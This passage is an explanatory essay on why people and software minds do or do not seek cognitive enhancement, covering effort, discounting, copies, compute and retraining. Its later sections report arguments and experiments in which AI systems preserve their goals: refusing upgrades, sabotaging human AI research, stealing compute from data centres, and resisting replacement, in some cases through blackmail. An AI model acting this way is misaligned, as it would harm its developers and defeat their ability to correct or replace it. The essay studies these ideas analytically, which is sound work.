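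However, repeating a letter test isn't useful for anything. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* notes that effort didn't help people reach a set goal in either the card test or the letter test. Someone who would pay to avoid the letters might happily spend an evening working out why their website keeps crashing. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people put more thought into choosing a film when the other options were poor and there was more to gain from finding the good one.

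People also vary a great deal in how much mental effort they choose to make. In the letter test, some people always chose the harder version and others always chose the easy one. In *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023) criticised the original method for assuming that everyone likes the easiest version best, since people who enjoy thinking probably don't. But what people say about themselves doesn't always predict what they do. In *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, 217 people described how willing they were to make mental effort, and their answers had no relation to how often they avoided it in the card test.

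David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, used people's own reports to study whether effort feels bad, because choices don't show this. They combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks and then rated their effort and feelings such as irritation and stress. The more effort a task took on average, the worse people felt. This was true of repetitive and varied tasks, and of people with and without a university education. The link was somewhat weaker in Asia.

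David and colleagues concluded that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. They suggested that people play chess despite the effort, because they enjoy things like winning and feeling competent. *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (Grund, Roelle and Schmid, 2026) argued that this conclusion was premature. It argued that the question used to measure effort actually measures how difficult a task is, and that the studies may not have included thinking that people chose to do for its own sake. A crossword fan absorbed in a clue is thinking hard, but may not feel frustrated. The studies also only observed that effort and unpleasant feelings occurred together, so frustration may have made some tasks seem more effortful.

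People may want to think better even if they find thinking unpleasant. Someone might love to know statistics but dread learning it. In the cost-benefit test, that dread is part of *c*, along with the fees and the lost evenings. Such a person should welcome an enhancement that takes no effort, while someone with no interest in statistics would still turn it down. The popularity of coffee, reminders and AI assistants suggests that many people welcome enhancements that take little effort, at least when they want the result.

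Dread can deter people from studying, as a fee can, but it varies more from person to person. A $500 tuition fee is the same for every student, while an evening of algebra is miserable for some and fun for others.

### Identity and fairness

Some people may refuse an enhancement because they want to remain who they are. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. They were much more reluctant to take drugs for traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than for traits such as memory.

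People's reluctance to enhance traits they see as fundamental to who they are would remain even if the drugs were free and safe. But it is weakest for abilities like memory, so it can't explain much of the reluctance to take drugs for thinking. It may also be easy to overcome. When an advertising slogan said a drug would enable people to be themselves, rather than enhance them, they were as interested in improving fundamental traits as less fundamental ones.

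Other people object that enhancement is unfair. Like private tutoring, a pill before an exam gives little advantage once every student takes it, so a student could sensibly want a ban and still take the pill as long as others do. Similarly, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin found that people who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised, but not more likely to want it for themselves.

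Concerns about fairness may therefore reduce demand mostly through rules. Duke University has treated unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating since 2011. Sports authorities ban amphetamine, methylphenidate and modafinil in competitions, according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*. The risk of punishment gives even people who see nothing wrong with the drugs a reason not to use them.

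People's attitudes to the method also affect whether they seek enhancement, as with embryo screening. According to *Pills or Push-Ups?*, the public regards drugs as fundamentally different from methods such as exercise and sleep in how well they work and how acceptable they are, although the two have effects of about the same size.

### What parents pay for an IQ point

Parents' spending on their children's cognitive development helps show whether price or lack of motive keeps people from seeking more enhancement, because some of this spending improves thinking without requiring the child to study. For example, lead damages developing brains and lowers IQ, so a child benefits from having less of it in the body.

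Agee and Crocker (1996), in *Parental altruism and child lead exposure*, studied parents' decisions about chelation, a drug treatment that helps the body get rid of lead. The treatment has no other benefit, so parents pay for it only to reduce their child's lead. From 256 observations, Agee and Crocker estimated that parents would pay more for a 1 percent reduction than it would save in medical treatment and remedial teaching. These parents evidently wanted more than to avoid those expenses, though some of what they paid for was probably better health or behaviour rather than a higher IQ.

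The few American estimates of the monetary value of one IQ point are substantial, given that nobody would notice a one-point difference in conversation. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* reports values of either about $600 or between $1,600 and $2,800, in 2016 dollars.

But they look small next to what a child could earn. Suppose an extra IQ point raises earnings by 1 percent, or $500 a year on a salary of $50,000. A two-year-old who goes on to work for 40 years from the age of 22 would earn an extra $20,000. If parents valued future dollars as much as present ones, they should be willing to pay up to that amount.

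But most people discount later gains, and the child's first extra earnings are about 20 years away.

| Parent's discount rate | Value today of $500 a year for 40 years, starting in about 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 |
| 3% | $6,399 |
| 5% | $3,234 |
| 7% | $1,723 |
| 10% | $727 |

Discount rates between about 5.5 and 11 percent would therefore explain the whole range of estimates, even if parents cared about a child's income as much as their own. These rates aren't unusual. A family with credit card debt at 20 percent interest would do better to pay it off, so the family might have good reason to spend less on an IQ point than the point will eventually be worth.

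Parents' impatience may affect their children's cognitive skills. In *Household Environmental Protection and the Intergenerational Transmission of Human Capital*, Agee and Crocker estimated parents' discount rates and found that lower rates, which mean more patience, were associated with higher cognitive skills in their young children. Impatience is part of what people want, so it belongs to the motive explanation. But it doesn't show a lack of interest in intelligence, because an impatient parent will also put too little into a pension.

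Other explanations fit the payments equally well. A parent who discounts future income at 5 percent but cares half as much about the child's income as about their own would pay about $1,617. Parents may also doubt that the treatment works, or lack the money. We can't tell from the estimates which explanation is right, but they are hard to reconcile with either extreme. Parents would pay nothing for an IQ point if they had no interest in intelligence, and far more than $2,800 if they had an overriding drive for it.

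*Willingness to Pay for Child Health Screening* notes that more people get tested for a condition when treatment becomes easier to obtain, and that avoiding the test can be the best choice when there is no treatment. So a parent who doesn't want to know a child's lead level may care a great deal about the child's mind but see no way to protect it.

### A course that is almost worth taking

An invented example shows how discomfort and impatience can decide whether someone seeks enhancement. An insurance clerk is considering an evening course in statistics. The clerk handles 200 claims a year, plans to stay in the job for ten more years, and expects the course to improve each decision by $2. The gain is

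200 × 10 × $2 = $4,000

The course fee is $800. The course takes 120 hours, and the clerk values a free hour at $15, which adds $1,800. The risk of new kinds of mistakes adds $100, for a total of $2,700. The clerk also finds statistics unpleasant and would pay $10 an hour to avoid the feeling, which adds $1,200 and brings the total to $3,900.

| Clerk's discount rate | Gain in today's money | Net result if the clerk doesn't mind statistics | Net result if the clerk dislikes it |
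|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,000 | +$1,300 | +$100 |
| 5% | $3,089 | +$389 | −$811 |
| 15% | $2,008 | −$692 | −$1,892 |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the clerk should take the course only if the discomfort is small. At 15 percent, the course isn't worth taking even for someone who doesn't mind statistics. If the clerk turned it down, a colleague who looked only at the $800 fee and the $4,000 gain might think the clerk didn't want to do the job better.

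If a free AI tutor could teach the same material in half the time, the lost evenings would cost $900, the discomfort $600 and the risk still $100, for a total of $1,600. Even the impatient clerk who dislikes statistics would come out $408 ahead. This clerk, who seemed indifferent to enhancement, would now have a reason to seek it without any change in goals or feelings.

A clerk who doesn't want to make better decisions would also ignore the tutor. For instance, if the insurer keeps the whole $4,000 and never rewards good work, *g* is close to zero for the clerk, no matter how much the company would gain.

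### How much each explanation accounts for

Price can account for nearly all of the restraint about drugs. Their benefits for healthy people are so small and unreliable that even a very ambitious person has little reason to take them. In the worked example about human restraint, the probability of weak demand among people who would seek cheap enhancement should therefore be nearer 0.8 than 0.1 for drugs. An observer who started from even odds would then raise the probability of a general lack of interest only to

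0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

or 53 percent.

Fees can't explain why so few people finish free online courses. The time and discomfort involved in study and training explain much more, and impatience explains why people give up when the benefits are years away. If impatience counts as a motive, motives matter about as much here as fees, time and discomfort together, though most of these people may still want to know more.

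The motive explanation is strongest for things that take almost no money or effort to try, such as looking something up with a free AI assistant. Some of the Americans who had never done so had no need to or didn't trust the answers, but it is hard to believe that all of them were eager to think better and were put off by the money or effort required. Many of the Americans who said no to a brain chip were probably worried about the risks of surgery or hacking, while others may have been content with the brain they have.

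Iodised salt comes closer to a free improvement. A lack of iodine during pregnancy and early childhood can lower a child's IQ by several points, and adding iodine to salt costs a few cents per person a year. Most of the world's households now use iodised salt. But governments and salt companies usually made the choice to add iodine, and it prevents a deficiency rather than raising anyone above normal. The wide use of iodised salt is therefore better evidence that people accept cheap improvements than that they seek them.

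No study has directly measured how much each reason contributes. On this evidence, the money, effort, time and risk involved in enhancement probably explain most of why people don't seek more of it. Limited motives explain a substantial part of the rest, mostly because people are impatient or already think well enough for what they want to do.

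## What can a software mind do that a person cannot?

The money, effort, time and risk that deter people from cognitive enhancement are different for a software mind, an agent that runs as a program. Someone can move it to faster hardware, run a thousand copies of it or retrain it, and it doesn't have to give up free time to study. An agent with these options might seek far more enhancement than people do, even if it cared no more than they do about thinking better.

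### Early lists of advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the ways a mind running on a computer might outperform a human one. Faster chips would let it think faster, and additional chips would let it consider more things at once. It could also improve its own code and pass a skill to another mind without years of teaching. Even a mind that ran only 10 percent faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year.

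AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a similar list of ten advantages from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Five concern hardware: faster components, faster internal signals, more components, more storage, and greater reliability and lifespan. The other five concern software: easy editing, easy copying, shared goals, shared memories, and new special-purpose modules, which might make programming feel as effortless as seeing.

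He compares a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor, which takes about 2 billion steps a second, or ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, so they couldn't cross a brain more than 60 centimetres wide and return within a hundredth of a second. Signals in an electronic brain could make the round trip in that time even if the brain were the size of a dwarf planet.

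But a system can be much slower than the speed of its parts suggests. Sevilla examined Kimi K2.6, an open model that produces about 35 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or roughly 1,600 words a minute. That is about ten times as fast as people talk, not ten million times. To write each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes, and fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

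### Adding hardware or running time

A language model can write out more of its reasoning before it answers if it has more running time, so it may try another method or find a mistake. Faster or additional chips can shorten the wait or run a larger model in the same time.

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two correct answers out of 30 problems. When they kept the model going for too long, it started to repeat itself.

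Broader evidence is harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many tests started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length. But developers were also using more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, so longer reasoning may explain only part of the speedup.

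Programs can also do better with the same weights if someone improves the tools, information and feedback they get. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an investor's annual report, describes an experiment in which the model GLM-5.1's score on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5 to 65.5 percent when these changed. This is closer to giving a person better equipment than to making them more intelligent, but it counts as cognitive enhancement under the broad definition.

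Providers usually charge by the token, so reasoning for ten times as long costs about ten times as much. At 35 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take nearly five minutes. The user can easily go back to less reasoning by asking for a short answer next time, but a student who regrets law school cannot get back the four years spent there.

Extra chips can't remove all of the delay in a language model's answer, because the model reads a question all at once but writes its answer in order, each token depending on the ones before it. Engineers partly solve this by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them together, which Sevilla estimates makes writing about three times as fast. Providers save money by serving more users from the same chips, but this slows each user's answer.

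The total capacity of the hardware available to AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI, November 2026). Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 77 percent more work by agents than a year earlier. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the index behind the larger figure also counts memory and the connections between chips. The index measures how much work all the chips could do, so it doesn't show that any particular agent became better at thinking.

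### Running copies

A person who wants a second mind to work on a problem has to find someone else, who will have plans of their own. A program's owner can start another copy in seconds if there is spare hardware. Sotala contrasted copying software with raising a child, which at the time cost an American family between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, not including specialised training.

Drawing on work by Robin Hanson, Sotala expected owners to keep adding copies until the next one would earn less than its hardware cost. Hardware would then determine the number of copies, much as food can determine the size of an animal population. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best models of October 2026, or about 1.9 billion based on a cheaper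 model.

Agents don't need to sleep, so those using the best models could together work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. But hours are a poor measure of output because the quality of an agent's work varies. Li and Bye also weren't sure there would be enough demand to keep so many agents busy.

Copies of today's models also share less than Bostrom imagined. He described a billion copies that synchronised their memories every hour. Copies of a language model start with the same training, but a copy usually has to read something another copy wrote, such as a shared file, to learn what that copy has discovered. This is much faster than teaching an apprentice, but it still takes time and compute.

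An owner can stop a copy as easily as start one, but stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending emails.

The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same task and keep the best result. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt a set of real software repairs. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each, and 56 percent had at least one working solution after 250 attempts. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles in December 2024, the model solved about 76 percent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 88 percent with 1,024. Using 172 times as much compute only halved the number of puzzles it got wrong.

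### How many attempts are worth paying for?

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might want many attempts but not an unlimited number. A task is worth $100, and each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. A free checker identifies correct answers without error. The deadline leaves time for only one round, so the agent must decide in advance how many copies to run.

Another attempt helps only if all the others fail. The value added by attempt number *k* is therefore

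$60 × 0.4^(*k* − 1)

For a task worth $10,000, every gain is a hundred times larger.

| Attempt | Gain on a $100 task | Gain on a $10,000 task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $6,000.00 |
| 2 | $24.00 | $2,400.00 |
| 3 | $9.60 | $960.00 |
| 4 | $3.84 | $384.00 |
| 5 | $1.54 | $153.60 |
| 6 | $0.61 | $61.44 |
| 7 | $0.25 | $24.58 |
| 8 | $0.10 | $9.83 |
| 9 | $0.04 | $3.93 |
| 10 | $0.02 | $1.57 |

If each attempt costs $2, the agent should stop after four on the $100 task, because a fifth would add only $1.54. If the price falls to $0.20, it should stop after seven. If attempts cost $2 but the task is worth $10,000, it should stop after nine. Making attempts ten times cheaper or the task a hundred times more valuable adds only a few attempts, because each attempt makes it less likely that another will be needed.

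When compute becomes cheaper, the agent spends less on the $100 task, going from $8 for four attempts to $1.40 for seven, but more tasks become worth trying. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, a task must be worth at least $3.33 to justify a $2 attempt, but only about 33 cents to justify a $0.20 attempt. Cheap compute could therefore greatly increase an agent's total demand for compute if the agent has many small tasks to do.

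Without the deadline, the agent could make one attempt at a time and stop at the first success. This would take 1.67 attempts on average and cost $3.33, less than half the $8 price of running four at once. The difference pays for speed, so an agent without a deadline needs less compute than one with a deadline.

### Shared mistakes

Copies of the same program tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the agent misunderstands a quarter of its $100 tasks so badly that every attempt fails, and succeeds on the others with probability 0.8 per attempt. A single attempt still succeeds 60 percent of the time, but no number of copies can raise the success rate above 75 percent. The second attempt adds an average of $12, instead of the $24 it would add if attempts were independent. The third adds $2.40 and the fourth $0.48. If each attempt costs $2, the agent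 should run three copies, and if each costs $0.20, it should run four instead of seven.

In the results from Brown and colleagues, the model needed 250 attempts at each repair to solve 56 percent of them, because some repairs were much harder for it than others. If every attempt had succeeded independently with probability 0.159, five attempts at each repair would have solved about 58 percent.

A software mind could reduce this problem by consulting a different model or changing the instructions, but models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

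### Imperfect checking

A correct answer is useful only if the agent can recognise it. Software tests and proof checkers make this fairly easy for some tasks. For others, such as choosing a business strategy, the agent may not know for years whether its answer was right. Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic test, common ways of choosing between answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts produced more correct answers.

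Suppose the agent makes one attempt at a time and submits the first answer that passes a check. The check passes every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the submitted answer is right with probability

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

On a hard task where only 1 percent of attempts are right, the probability is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

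In that case, most answers that pass the check are wrong, and more compute will only produce wrong answers faster. A better checker would help this agent more than another thousand copies of itself.

### Steps that must run in order

Copies save time only on work that the agent can divide. Sotala cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, they finish it

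1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *n*)

times as fast as one processor would. For example, an agent needs 90 minutes to search a company's files for a bug and 10 minutes to test the repair. Ten copies can share the search and finish the whole job in 19 minutes. A hundred copies need 10.9 minutes, and even a million need slightly more than 10, because nobody can test the repair before finding the bug.

Sotala noted that extra processors can let a program solve a larger problem in the same time, or the same problem in more detail. A weather service with more processors might publish its forecast at the usual hour but divide the map into smaller squares.

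Some steps depend on the outside world. A medical trial that follows patients for a year takes a year, however many copies analyse the results. Sotala described a possible "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. These researchers might still have to wait for someone to build the computers.

### Retraining

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can give the model lasting knowledge or skills. It is the software method most like schooling, except that everyone who runs the new version benefits. Better software can also matter more than better hardware. Sotala cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

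Sotala suggested that a digital mind might make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each in a different way, test them for a long time and delete the failures. Nobody could safely do this with human brains. But Sotala warned that this process would be slow and difficult if intelligence turned out to be a collection of special tricks rather than something a short theory could explain. Today's models are hard to understand in this way. Developers can rarely identify which weights to change, so they train the model on new examples or rewards and test the result.

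Training a leading model is expensive, though a small adjustment may be cheap. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Epoch AI. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ a second. If each chip does useful work 40 percent of the time, training takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $2 an hour. With 200,000 chips, it would take about ten weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so the newest models probably take much more.

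A developer who keeps a model's old weights can go back to them if the new version is worse, but a person cannot return their brain to an earlier state. This lowers *r*, the expected loss from side effects, for the developer. The expected loss may be different for the model, because retraining can also change its goals.

Developers choose the data, start the training and decide which version to release, so a model that wants to be retrained usually can't arrange it alone. But models do take part in the research. Campbell (2026) describes an estimate Anthropic made in September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 percent in February. The rise was very steep, though the exact figure should be treated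 with some caution because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it.

An AI system could lead a research project without having the authority to retrain itself. This distinction would weaken if developers handed over more of the decisions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and only the supply of compute limits the pace. Extra hardware would then speed up retraining as well as let the finished model think for longer.

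### What still makes compute costly

Copying a program costs almost nothing, but running it requires chips, electricity and buildings that belong to someone. The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has cost about $35 billion. An AI system usually has access to such hardware only because a company or customer has given it an account, often with a spending limit. To get more computing power, it has to persuade someone, earn money, or break the rules.

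Compute is getting cheaper, but it is still scarce. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that the capacity to run models of a fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand estimate is rough because it mixes small models with large ones. But Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times, as we would expect if compute were scarce.

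Factories can't quickly fill the gap. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Li and Bye point to another bottleneck, the fast memory that AI chips need. An agent with unlimited money could outbid other buyers for existing chips, but it would have to wait for more to be made.

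Stealing compute is also harder than it once seemed. Sotala estimated that 12,000 copies of a digital mind could run on hacked personal computers. He assumed that the mind could take over as many computers as the best criminals of the time, that each computer would be a hundred times as powerful as in 2012, and that the mind would need relatively little computing power. Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill the memory of dozens of ordinary laptops. An agent trying to run such a model secretly would do better to break into a data centre, but the owner might notice the missing capacity.

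Scarcity also matters for the second part of the cost-benefit test, which is whether another use of the same resources would do better. A chip running one more attempt at a $100 task can't serve a paying customer at the same time. The owner has a reason to care about this, but the agent may not. If nobody charges the agent for compute and it has no goal or instruction to save any, *c* is close to zero for the agent until it reaches its quota.

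### Software and human methods compared

The costs and delays in the table are typical rather than exact. The entries for hardware and copies assume that spare chips exist.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Can it be undone? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Years of effort and lost wages | Years | Hardly | A student can attend only one lesson at a time |
| Notes | Almost nothing | Seconds | Yes | Someone has to find and read them |
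| Stimulants | Price of a pill, plus health risks | About an hour | Usually, though dependence can last | Little benefit for healthy people |
| More hardware or running time | Charge per token or chip-hour | Seconds to hours | Yes | Some steps must run in order |
| Parallel copies | Cost of one copy times the number of copies | Seconds to start | Yes, but not what the copies did | Shared mistakes and poor checking |
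| Retraining | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Hours to months | Yes, if someone keeps the old weights | Developers decide, and the effects are hard to predict |

Notes are the human method most like extra running time, since both are quick, inexpensive to try and easy to abandon. People use notes all the time but rarely try anything that would permanently change their brains. A developer with a saved copy of a model has much less reason to be cautious about changing it, because the saved copy can be restored.

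A company can get some of the benefits of copying a software mind by hiring more people. Sotala pointed out that organisations can do more in parallel this way but can't make any single person think faster. Their members also have their own interests, whereas copies of one program may share a goal.

People, however, need less permission to improve their thinking. An adult can start a notebook or drink coffee without asking anyone, while an AI system in 2026 usually depends on its developer for retraining and on whoever pays its running costs for other improvements.

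## Could an AI have its own reasons to refuse enhancement?

An AI system might have the permission and the money to retrain itself and still have a reason not to. For example, retraining might make a train-scheduling program much better at planning timetables, but the new version might have a slightly different goal, such as saving fuel instead of making trains run on time. If it let trains run late to save fuel, it would be a poor replacement by the present program's standards, however well it could plan.

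### Keeping the same goals

Goal preservation is an agent's interest in keeping its final goals unchanged. Bostrom included it in his list of convergent instrumental goals because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal in the future if it still has that goal then. The argument applies only to final goals, not to instrumental ones such as the route a parcel-delivery program plans to take, which the program will change whenever a road closes.

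Bostrom thinks goal preservation is even more basic than survival for software. A program that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any one of them, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. He also describes cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify that it had, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal. It might also drop goals that would almost never affect its decisions, to save storage space.

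*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) cites earlier formal work which found that a perfect maximiser keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. Real agents are not perfect maximisers, and the paper concludes that an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goals as it modifies itself, though incomplete knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. For example, if each change preserved 95 percent of an agent's agreement with its original goals, about 60 percent would remain after ten changes and about 8 percent after fifty. An agent that foresaw this drift would have a reason to modify itself rarely, but one that optimises imperfectly may not foresee it.

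Some philosophers doubt that rational agents need to protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before she finishes unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. On the paper's account, she has done nothing irrational. The critic replied that deciding not to press the button was a mistake, because she still wanted the wall painted when she made that decision.

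Who is right seems to depend on what Marian wants. She should press the button if she wants the wall to be blue, but she has no reason to if she only wants to act on whatever goals she has at the time. An AI of the second kind would not object to retraining that changed its goals, so a general argument that AIs will refuse enhancement has to assume they are of the first kind.

### An AI with its own alignment problem

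Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intended. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar task for an agent that builds a more capable successor. The agent chooses the successor's exact design, but the successor will be much more intelligent than the agent. The paper argues that building a successor that shares your goals isn't deeply different from keeping your own goals the same over time.

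Salib, a law professor, argues against self-improvement on the grounds that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons to worry about its improved version as people have to worry about an AI more capable than they are. The more capable AI might pursue the wrong goals and be too powerful to stop. Salib says that words like "fear" can be metaphors, since the argument only requires an AI to act as if it had goals and could foresee threats to them.

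In his main example, an AI that makes paperclips considers building a more capable one. If it tells the new AI to collect steel, the new AI might take apart the computers the old one runs on. The old AI could instead pass on a copy of its own objective, the formula that developers used to reward it in training. But if the formula counts only the clips each AI makes itself, the two AIs will compete for metal.

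The old AI could avoid this competition by sharing a single score with the new one, or by retraining itself with the same formula. Salib argues that this could still fail because of goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns to pursue something that only coincided with the reward. The old AI may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. The new version might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, and learn to value casting. It would make more paperclips, but the old AI would still count the upgrade as a failure if it valued bending.

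Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI in a virtual world where keys were scarce, rewarding it only for opening locked chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value keys as well.

An AI can't easily copy such learned goals into a new version, because they are spread across billions of weights that are very hard to interpret. *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, a forum post, makes a similar argument. One reader replied that an AI already contains its goals and can improve the parts that don't affect them. Another asked how the AI could identify those parts without knowing where the goals are. The answer probably depends on the program. A program with a separate search tool can replace that tool without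 changing anything else, but a single large network has no such clear boundaries.

### When the risk is worth taking

Even a serious risk of changed goals doesn't settle the matter, because the gain may be larger. In the cost-benefit test, this risk is part of *r*. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of what it wants if it stays as it is, 1,000 if it upgrades and keeps its goals, and nothing if it upgrades and its goals change. If the upgrade itself is free, it is worth having when the probability *p* of keeping the goals satisfies

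*p* × 1,000 > 100

so a chance of just over 10 percent is enough. Other invented numbers give very different thresholds.

| Agent's situation | Result without upgrade | Result with upgrade if goals survive | Chance of keeping goals must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goal | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Ambitious goal, but the owner will soon replace the agent | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Modest goal, nearly achieved | 95 | 100 | 95% |

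An agent with a modest goal should usually decline, while an ambitious one might accept a high risk, especially if it will soon lose its position anyway. The argument for refusing is therefore weaker for agents with unbounded goals, the ones Bostrom most expected to seek enhancement. It is stronger if a changed successor would destroy things the agent wants. In the first row, a successor that destroyed 1,000 units of them would raise the threshold for accepting from 10 to 55 percent.

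### Which ability comes first?

Salib argues that whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its current goals.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see danger, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align |
| Improve, align, see danger | Improves without pausing |
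| See danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align |
| See danger, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align, see danger, improve | Improves as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see danger | Improves as soon as it can |

The AI refuses enhancement whenever it can see the danger before it can deal with that danger. Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because seeing the danger is easiest and alignment is hardest. Most people can follow a film about a machine that turns on its makers, but only a few can build better AI than already exists, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, Salib argues, that would be good news too, because people could expect to soon solve it themselves.

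But seeing a danger doesn't always stop people. Many AI researchers understand the risks and still build more capable systems, partly because they expect competitors to build them if they don't. AIs that wanted to refuse enhancement could face the same pressure from competitors.

Salib expects AIs to be better than people at avoiding a race to self-improve. They might show each other their code to prove what they plan to do, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. At first, only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves, which would also make agreement easier. AIs might even sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building something more capable. They would have an extra motive to do so because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

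Salib acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. But his argument relies on AIs being unable to read the goals in a successor's weights. An AI that could read a rival's intentions could probably also check its own successor's goals, and would then have less reason to refuse enhancement.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered similar obstacles to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. War or an energy shortage could stop it, but he thought the most likely obstacles were motivational. Machines more intelligent than any human might not want to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realised that doing so would be against their interests.

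Chalmers thought it far from obvious that any such obstacle would arise. A single AI that greatly valued creating more intelligent AIs might be enough to start an intelligence explosion if it came first, though other AIs might be able to restrain it if it came later. Salib's argument therefore requires both that most AIs prefer caution and that they stop the ones that don't.

### A plateau that has not happened

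In May 2024, Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He counted an AI as human-level if it could do every kind of mental work as well as an average person. Models in 2026 outperform most people in mathematics and programming, though not in everything, and progress has sped up.

However, AI companies direct this progress, and Salib acknowledged that people themselves could push AI past human level. The lack of a plateau is therefore good evidence that AIs haven't stopped people from improving them, but we can infer little from it about what AIs would choose.

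AIs help with AI research when people ask them to, as Claude does at Anthropic. Salib reported that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, could already explain why an AI might fear a more capable successor. But developers train models to do the work people give them, and a model that can explain the danger may have no lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

Simulated tests give some evidence of goal preservation. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which an AI agent working for a fictional company read emails saying that another AI with different goals would replace it. In many cases, the agent acted to protect its original goal, sometimes by attempting blackmail. The researchers designed these situations to create a conflict, so the results don't show how often agents would act this way in ordinary use. Resisting replacement by an AI known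 to have different goals also differs from declining an upgrade with uncertain effects.

### An economic model of self-restraint

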